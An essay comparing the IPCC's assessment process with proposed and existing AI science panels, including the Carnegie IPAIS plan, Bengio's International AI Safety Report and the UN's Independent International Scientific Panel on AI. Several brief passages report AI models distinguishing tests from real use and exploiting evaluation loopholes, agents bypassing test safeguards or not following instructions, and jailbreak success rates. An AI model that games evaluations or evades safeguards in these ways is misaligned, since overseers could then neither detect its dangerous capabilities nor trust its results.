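# An IPCC for AI: the proposals, the panels that followed and their critics

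## How the climate panel works

An "IPCC for AI" means an international body that reviews research on artificial intelligence for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate research. In October 2023 a group that included the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed such a body, the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). After its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All three are meant to assess evidence, not to write rules or inspect laboratories.

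The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and in its rules "the Panel" means those governments meeting in plenary, not the scientists. The IPCC does no research of its own. For each cycle, it recruits authors to review published research and write a scientific assessment, which explains what the research shows, how sure they are of it and where they disagree. One working group covers the physical science, a second covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and a third covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Each group writes a volume, and a synthesis report then brings the volumes together.

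The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, which ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers and produced about 8,000 pages, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues.

### From outline to approved summary

Each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide in plenary whether the report should go ahead, and if so with what outline, schedule and budget. In *Governmental Approval*, which draws on first-hand observation of plenaries between 2014 and 2022, De Pryck describes delegates weighing single words even at this stage. Some have objected to the term "fossil fuel", because oil-producing countries wanted to turn attention away from the main causes of warming.

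The working group's elected officers, known as its bureau, then select the authors from candidates nominated by governments and accredited observer organisations. The bureau may also add people it knows from their publications. Under the IPCC's written procedures (IPCC, 2013), author teams should have a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, some newcomers, and at least one member (normally two or more) from a developing country.

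The authors write a first draft from the published literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. Outside experts, who put themselves forward, then normally have eight weeks to comment. Experts and governments then have at least another eight weeks to comment on a second draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, every chapter has two or more review editors, who make sure that the authors deal with all the comments, and the panel publishes comments and replies once the report is out. The 2007 volume on impacts drew more than 40,000 comments, from 1,181 experts but only 41 governments.

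Line-by-line approval comes last. It usually takes a week, or two when the session is online. The authors sit on a podium facing the delegations, and a screen shows the text one sentence at a time, with tracked changes. Delegates object that a sentence is unclear, unbalanced or inconsistent with the underlying chapter, and the authors respond and suggest new wording. If a dispute continues, the chair can send it to a "contact group", led jointly by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to a "huddle" at the back of the room. A sentence is approved when nobody else asks to speak.

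According to De Pryck, governments in these sessions can hardly change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the panel to severe criticism, but they can agree among themselves to delete it. The authors' last resort is to threaten to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author in the fifth cycle, recalls that when delegates nearly struck out a paragraph on climate justice, this threat "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative".

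Only the summary needs line-by-line agreement from governments, which the IPCC calls "approval". Governments agree to the longer part of the synthesis report section by section, which is called "adoption". The full volumes get "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having argued over the sentences, and the cover must say "not approved in detail". Most of the assessment's 8,000 pages are therefore the authors' responsibility.

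All of the IPCC's work is meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC, 2010). A report may set out how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, or what a carbon tax would cost, but it may not tell a government to take that path or levy that tax. Under the IPCC's governing principles (2013), reports may discuss factors that bear on particular policies, as long as they do so objectively. The boundary is hard to maintain in practice, and *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a review of research on the question, treats policing it as a defining feature of the panel's controversies. Even the sympathetic history *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) blurs the boundary by saying that the first report, in 1990, urged global climate action, which is hard to do while staying neutral on policy.

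### Likelihood and confidence

Authors also have to use a shared vocabulary to report how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for this, and the IPCC kept them for its sixth assessment cycle.

Confidence is a judgment in words, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors reach it by asking how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the studies agree (low, medium or high). It does not stand for a probability. Likelihood does, and authors use it when they can put numbers on the uncertainty, whether from observations, from models or from expert judgment:

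| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means a probability of at least about 66%, so anything that is "very likely" is "likely" too.

*Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the summary of the sixth cycle's physical-science volume, states that human influence is "very likely the main driver" of the retreat of the world's glaciers since the 1990s. "Very likely" means a probability of 90–100%, and a footnote defines "main driver" as responsible for more than half of the change. The sentence therefore means that there is at least a 90% chance that people caused more than half of the retreat, not that people caused 90% of it. The same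 paragraph gives no probability that people have influenced Antarctic ice loss, stating that there is only limited evidence, with medium agreement, of such an influence.

When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the scale and state a finding as fact. The fifth assessment found it "extremely likely" (95–100%, an extra step that authors sometimes use) that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares the two summaries, calls the sixth assessment's "unequivocal" perhaps the most prominent change. The newer statement is more certain but claims less, since it says that humans have warmed the planet without specifying how much of the warming they caused.

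Mastrandrea and colleagues warn in the guidance that groups of experts tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stick too closely to the numbers in the previous report. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to report on the improbable but very damaging outcomes in the tails of a distribution, since a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability.

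### Two other designs

The IPCC's closest relative, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, gives governments less control. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) compares the two. IPBES member states help to set the scope of an assessment and approve the summary, but typically in less detail than the IPCC's delegates do. IPBES forms working groups when it needs them and dissolves them afterwards. Its authors draw on Indigenous and local knowledge and on reports from governments and charities, as well as on journals. The IPCC also accepts some unreviewed reports, so this difference is one of degree. Pouget and colleagues think the flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review found that it needed to do more to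 feed its work into policy.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is much older than the IPCC and gives governments less control over its text. The General Assembly set it up in 1955 to assess the levels and effects of ionising radiation. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the result. The committee's standing comes from reporting directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) adds that UNSCEAR has stable funding from the UN's regular budget, whereas the IPCC relies partly on voluntary contributions. UNSCEAR sets no standards itself, but bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to set theirs.

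UNSCEAR has kept its authority for seven decades without line-by-line approval, but under easier conditions than the IPCC has had. Only 31 states take part, radiation science moves comparatively slowly, and the committee avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology, the subject on which governments would be most likely to disagree.

### The record

The case for the IPCC starts with the timing of its reports. The 1990 report came two years before the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries still negotiate, and Bremer and Wagner credit it with a decisive role in the treaty's creation. The second assessment, in 1995, preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The fifth was completed in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, which Bremer and Wagner say it "triggered", though the agreement had many other causes. Buck and colleagues make the more modest and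 more defensible point that once governments have approved a summary line by line, they seldom dispute its science in the treaty talks. This is political legitimacy, meaning that governments accept a report as a fair basis for decisions, and it is separate from the report's scientific quality.

After six IPCC assessments, the world emits considerably more greenhouse gas than it did in 1990. The atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide averaged 410 parts per million in 2019, up 19 parts per million from 2011. Some climate researchers have concluded that the panel's task is futile and that scientists should abandon it. Bremer and Wagner do not go that far, and they point out that the IPCC cannot be blamed for what governments fail to do. But the nine IPCC contributors they interviewed raised questions about its changing role, and they describe an organisation in something like an identity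 crisis. Their sample was small and leaned towards senior physical scientists from the global North.

Approving a report does not commit a government to its findings. In 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the special report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, at the UN climate talks, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text "welcoming" the report.

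Critics also charge that consensus makes the panel understate danger. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that political compromise has produced overly optimistic predictions of climate impacts. De Pryck's account makes this plausible. Observers of the early IPCC documented repeated attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to steer attention towards the remaining uncertainties, and other researchers suggest that governments water down summaries with vague terms and caveats. In 2014 several governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Frustrated authors suggested that the text had become a summary *by* policymakers. But De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the summary clearer. The examples also concern wording that governments weakened or challenged, more than forecasts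 that later proved too mild. They are much stronger evidence against the summaries than against the chapters, which is why some researchers want the chapters to be more visible.

The newest weakness is delay. The seventh cycle began in 2023, and at six meetings in a row, the latest in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed to agree on when its three volumes should appear. They disagree over whether all three should be ready for the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress, which ends at a UN summit in late 2028. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want them by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting, arguing that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour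 and lets more countries take part in the reviews. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* records Kenya calling a slower timetable a "great equaliser" for authors from developing countries, and India calling the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, observes that both camps say they are defending inclusivity.

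The sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four options left after Addis Ababa. All four would deliver the physical-science volume in April or May 2028, but they differ on when the volumes on impacts and mitigation would follow. The mitigation volume, which comes last, would arrive in September 2028 on the fastest plan and in July 2029 on the slowest. The stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, so even the fastest plan would deliver these two volumes too late for that phase, though in time for the summit.

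The Addis Ababa meeting also ended without a budget, which left the panel with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, but postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, told *Le Figaro* that this was true, "but under very difficult conditions".

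## The case for a panel run by independent experts

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel that would report on AI as the IPCC does on climate change, but without government delegates. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published in the *Financial Times* on 19 October, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, argued that governments lacked an "independent, expert-led body" to tell them what AI systems could already do and to make evidence-based predictions about what was coming.

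Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), with seven signatories. Two of them ran AI companies, Suleyman at Inflection AI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Schmidt had stepped down as Google's chief executive in 2011 and had since chaired a US commission on AI and national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Ian Bremmer led Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. Philip Zelikow, a historian, had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission.

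### Facts before rules

Suleyman and Schmidt thought lawmakers did not understand what AI is, how fast it was developing or where the biggest risks lay. They considered calls to "just regulate" as simplistic as calls to press on. A trusted account of the facts had to come before any rules, they said, because "politicians (and the public) need to know what they are regulating, and why". They wanted researchers to write that account inside a body that did no research of its own and proposed no policy. They argued that a body with this narrow role could avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active one, and would be cheap to run.

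The demand for facts before rules is the most disputable part of this case, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about the harm they do builds up slowly. The Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel also said in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

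If that is right, putting facts first favours late regulation, and Suleyman and Schmidt did warn against "over-regulating". Their best reply is that a panel does not have to wait for proof. They wanted it to give early warning, including estimates of where AI models might be in three years, which legislators could act on.

### How IPAIS would differ from the IPCC

The Carnegie outline has seven design principles:

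- Global engagement: experts from around the world would take part, so that governments and companies everywhere trusted the results.
- Science-led and expert-driven: specialists from companies, universities, governments and civil society would produce analyses free of opinion and commercial bias.
- Focused: the panel would cover safety and security and leave other questions about AI to other bodies.
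- Impartial: it would protect companies' intellectual property, so that they felt able to share detailed information.
- Minimal entanglement with politics: it would have no power to regulate or make policy.
- Internationally recognised benchmarks: it would help to develop shared tests for tracking progress in AI.
- Independent: it would have stable funding, and so a free hand in its analysis.

Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that IPAIS would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, with researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Researchers do write the IPCC's reports, but governments control the panel itself. Leaving out government delegates is the plan's biggest change from the IPCC model. It would avoid disputes like the one over the IPCC's timetable, but it would also remove the approval step that makes governments reluctant to contest the science later.

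IPAIS would also have a narrower scope than the IPCC, which covers climate change as a whole. It would make bolder forecasts, because the IPCC projects what would happen under different levels of emissions, whereas IPAIS would estimate when AI will reach particular milestones, and experts have no agreed way of doing that. Unlike the IPCC, IPAIS would take confidential information from companies, and use public sources where they refused. Where no agreed measures of AI progress existed, it would help to produce them, which is hard to reconcile with doing no research.

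The heads of two AI companies, Inflection and Anthropic, signed a plan for independent assessment, which is awkward because both companies would have supplied information to the panel and governments would have used its findings to decide how to regulate them. The proposed safeguards were a mixed group of experts, stable funding and no say over policy. These are incomplete, because a panel with no power over rules can still understate a risk, and this one would have depended on companies for its most valuable evidence. Suleyman and colleagues themselves left long-term funding and protection from politicisation for further discussion. In their favour, they were asking companies, including their own, to start reporting before any law required it.

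### Earlier and later versions of the idea

In December 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for governments and experts. In 2024 it merged with the AI programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

A few months before the IPAIS proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI". Its eleven authors, who included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, liked the aim but doubted that such a body could build a consensus. It would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to review, whereas a recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. AI experts would also lack the mature discipline that helps climate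 scientists withstand pressure from governments. Ho and colleagues suggested that "less institutionalized" advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that he supported a body for AI like the IPCC as a first step towards stronger international bodies.

The most recent variant leaves out governments altogether. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani thinks the international AI summits are too political to do it. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. NeurIPS relies on the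 AI industry for much of its funding, but Bommasani believes that conflict-of-interest rules can contain the problem.

Bommasani, who also helped write the Safety Report, calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. But gathering what the research shows is different from getting a scientific field to agree on it, and in Bommasani's view nobody had yet built a way to reach that agreement. The paper predates the UN panel.

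### Who writes the Safety Report

The Safety Report is the closest existing equivalent to IPAIS. At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an international report, and the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it. The UK government published the report's guiding principles in February 2024 and described them as inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC.

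Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD made nominations. The chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups comment on a full draft. The writers adopt the comments they find appropriate.

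The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first report, gives the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The writers may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed if they judge it to be high-quality. They must stay neutral on policy, as IPCC authors must, but no government approves their text.

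According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the first full edition. But governments are closely involved in the process. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the edits and advises Bengio, the chair, on making the text suitable for policymakers. Some of the panel's members are officials. In 2024 the United States chose someone from its Department of Commerce, and the United Arab Emirates chose someone from its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. None of the members can overrule Bengio, so the report's independence depends heavily on his judgment and on the host government keeping its word.

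Bengio's approach to companies was at first the opposite of IPAIS's. Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim report's team excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. Japan's nominee to the advisory panel nevertheless came from Sony. Bengio then invited companies to submit evidence, and by 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The interim report's reference list uses an asterisk to mark anything published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. Readers can see how much of the evidence comes from industry, but not what evidence companies keep private.

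Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Only one member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, had a dissent printed in the interim report. Seoighe found the tone excessively negative and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also called the neglect of human-rights assessments a significant omission, but told the news site Silicon Republic that the team had dealt with this objection by January 2025 (*'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025).

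That is a small success for recorded dissent, but one objection from 32 panel members does not mean the other 31 agreed with one another. The interim report's contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

### Editions and updates

| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI summit in Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full edition | AI summit in Paris |
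| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and the risks they raise |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | AI summit in India |

Speed is the clearest advantage of leaving decisions to a chair. Bengio's team published the interim report six months after the UK commissioned it. The IPCC's sixth cycle took about eight years, though for a far larger body of work. Even a yearly report proved too slow. Bengio (2025), in the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, wrote that the field can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks, and promised short updates between editions. In the second update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

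The 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems, and no longer covers bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright. Bengio wanted it to complement the UN panel's broader work. The narrower scope is also closer to the safety and security focus that Suleyman and colleagues had proposed. The report is more cautious about timelines than IPAIS would have been. It presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress, along with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

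### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of their findings have dated quickly. They found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

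By July 2026 the US government was intervening in the release of new models. It had directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because their cyber capabilities raised national security concerns (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). It also asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while assessments took place. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

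The finding on biological weapons rests on indirect evidence. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. These results do not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how much material obstacles still hold people back. But the companies' decisions show that they took the possibility seriously enough to accept the burden of extra safeguards.

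The writers were more reassuring about loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Their most worrying evidence was that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. In September 2026 the UN panel warned more directly that autonomous agents had breached safeguards during a security test, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

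Bengio has spoken more freely in interviews than in the report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. The distinction is fair, but it is hard for readers to separate the two roles when he also has the final say on a policy-neutral text.

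### Use by governments and a third edition

Policymakers have paid attention to the report, but it is hard to show that they have acted on it. Ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, though the United States declined to back it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* covers a session in which Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, discussed with Bengio how to turn safety findings into workable guardrails. Neither example shows that a government based a law or a regulatory decision on the report's findings.

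The report also has no permanent host. In early 2025 the UK government agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they chose a long-term international host. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, written with Oxford researchers, had already proposed one option, a separate UN report that would run alongside this one. The UK government has said that future reports will appear on the Safety Report's own website, but neither the government nor Bengio appears to have announced a third edition by early December 2026. Bengio now also oversees a second assessment as co-chair of the UN panel.

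## The case for a panel under the United Nations

The argument for the UN starts from political legitimacy. A report influences governments only if they accept the body that wrote it, and they are more likely to accept a body they belong to. Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, whereas the UN has 193 member states. The preliminary report of the UN's own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

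These countries also have a lot to gain from a shared assessment, because most governments lack the expertise to examine a frontier model themselves. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026).

Governments can belong to the UN without accepting its reports. If a UN report skipped the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC uses, it would come from a body with wide membership, but governments would not have committed to its text.

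### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues set out the fullest early plan for a UN assessment in a 2024 Carnegie and Oxford paper, written while governments were still negotiating whether to have a panel. They argued that no single body could be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once.

One difficulty is scope. A panel can quickly produce a report on the dangers of the most advanced systems, but this would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI. Pouget and colleagues counted China and France among them. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and the UK and the United States might object that it diluted attention to the risks.

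A panel would also have to decide what evidence to use. Relying on peer-reviewed research would help keep its work rigorous, but much of the newest work on AI appears outside journals, and some of it never leaves the companies. A panel that relied on journals would therefore fall behind. If it used company data, it would have to check figures from firms with an interest in the result.

The last is who writes the report. Independent scientists can write quickly and report unwelcome findings. Officials accept a text more readily when they have helped write it, but their involvement slows the work and lets politics influence the text, especially where authors must judge how likely a future scenario is.

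Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on AI's risks and benefits over several years, with governments shaping the text much as they do at the IPCC. They thought the negotiation itself would be valuable because the officials involved would carry what they learned into other talks. A separate body would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, with independent academics controlling the text.

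They considered three hosts for the yearly report and found none perfect. The network of national AI safety institutes had close knowledge of frontier models but covered few countries. The OECD had long experience of technical reports but consisted mainly of rich states, and China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but lacked steady funding.

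The two reports would inform each other, but a delay to one would not hold up the other. Pouget and colleagues pointed to the Stern Review, a 2006 study commissioned by the UK government on the economics of climate change. It influenced the UN's work without any formal link.

They also warned against a compromise in which scientists would write a purely technical report under the UN's name. Such a report could dilute the content on AI risks and still lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. But they conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

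Their diagnosis is persuasive, but the slow half of their plan, a UN report, is hard to defend for AI. They wrote that the IPCC's process takes five to seven years, so a UN report begun in 2024 on that schedule would appear between 2029 and 2031. They acknowledged that similar bodies had failed to match the IPCC's success and that the IPCC itself was struggling with politicisation.

In spring 2025, during the UN negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which looked for a faster way to involve governments. Trager had also worked on the Carnegie and Oxford paper. Under the new Oxford proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write a yearly report and a council of 40 states would review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text or approving the report would take a two-thirds majority,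 or 27 states.

Under the system Morse and colleagues proposed, it would have taken 14 governments to hold up a report, whereas a single government can do so at the IPCC. But 27 states on the council could also have rewritten a finding against the authors' will, which IPCC delegates cannot do in practice.

### What the General Assembly created

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. After nearly a year of work, it recommended an international scientific panel. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating one. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

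Under the resolution, the panel reviews existing research and issues a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with thematic briefs when it sees a need. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. It cannot cover military uses of AI.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts Guterres proposed, with the United States voting against. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The experts include computer scientists, economists, lawyers and doctors, and come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

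The negotiators mainly disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel, through which they could give guidance on its administration and governance. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

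The developing countries had a reasonable case, because a panel without government oversight still needs experts and money, and rich countries have more of both.

The richer countries largely won, and the UN panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary of governments. The two sides agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. They also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, because the agencies compete with one another for mandates and donors. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, though the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

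Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the resolution left the panel's rules of procedure to its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Bengio described the resulting methods to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Members chose among seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who had no more say than the other members. Every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group met weekly to handle urgent decisions about the text. The whole panel also met weekly.

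This explains who did the work, but not how the panel decides on content without a consensus. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that gap in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, and asked the panel to publish its method. Dignum was not opposed to the idea of a panel, having served on the advisory body that recommended it. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still complained of the panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

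### One sentence under three sets of rules

The panel's first thematic brief shows how much these arrangements matter. The panel wrote that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction a plausible outcome of AI, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". A government with a large AI industry might want the word "extinction" removed.

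At the IPCC, a government's delegate could object to a sentence in the summary during line-by-line approval. The government could not dictate a replacement, but it could block the sentence by refusing to give way. A sentence cut from the summary would remain in the underlying chapter.

The same government would have much less power over the Safety Report. Its nominee on the advisory panel could object to the word, but Bengio would decide whether to keep it. The nominee could ask for a printed dissent if he did, but no one could make him restore the word once he had cut it.

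The government would have no formal chance to object at the UN panel. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". A panel member from that country could object, but members promise not to take instructions from any government. The member would have to persuade the other 39, and the panel has not explained how many objections it takes to remove a sentence. A member who lost the argument could cite the preliminary report's disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point, but the report prints no individual dissents.

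The UN panel is therefore more like the Safety Report than the IPCC, except that 40 people share the authority that Bengio holds alone there. It also resembles UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, though Pouget and colleagues thought that model would suit AI less well because the field moves faster and is more contested.

Governments still have power over the panel because they appointed its members, whose terms end in 2029, and some governments fund its work. But they do not approve its wording, so a government that dislikes the passage on extinction can reject it without contradicting anything its own delegates approved.

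### The preliminary report

The panel had three months between its first meeting, in March 2026, and its first deadline. It met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first full report is due in 2027.

The scope of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is much broader than that of the 2026 Safety Report. Its seven working groups covered AI science; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and noted cases in which they had not.

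Much of the rest concerns who benefits from AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Companies built 91% of the notable models released in 2025. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

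The panel also found benefits, but mainly where other conditions were met. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of thousands because a care network could treat them afterwards. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, but the students who had used it did worse on a later test. A tutoring system that gave guided hints raised practice performance by 127% and reduced the harm to test results.

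These findings support the case for a UN panel. They matter to countries that use AI but do not build it, and a report confined to the dangers of frontier models would have left most of them out. On advanced AI, the panel relies partly on existing work, citing the 2026 Safety Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. Pouget and colleagues had wanted an expert report to feed into the UN's work in this way, but warned that relying on it too heavily could make some states feel excluded. That warning still applies because Bengio leads both the panel and the Safety Report.

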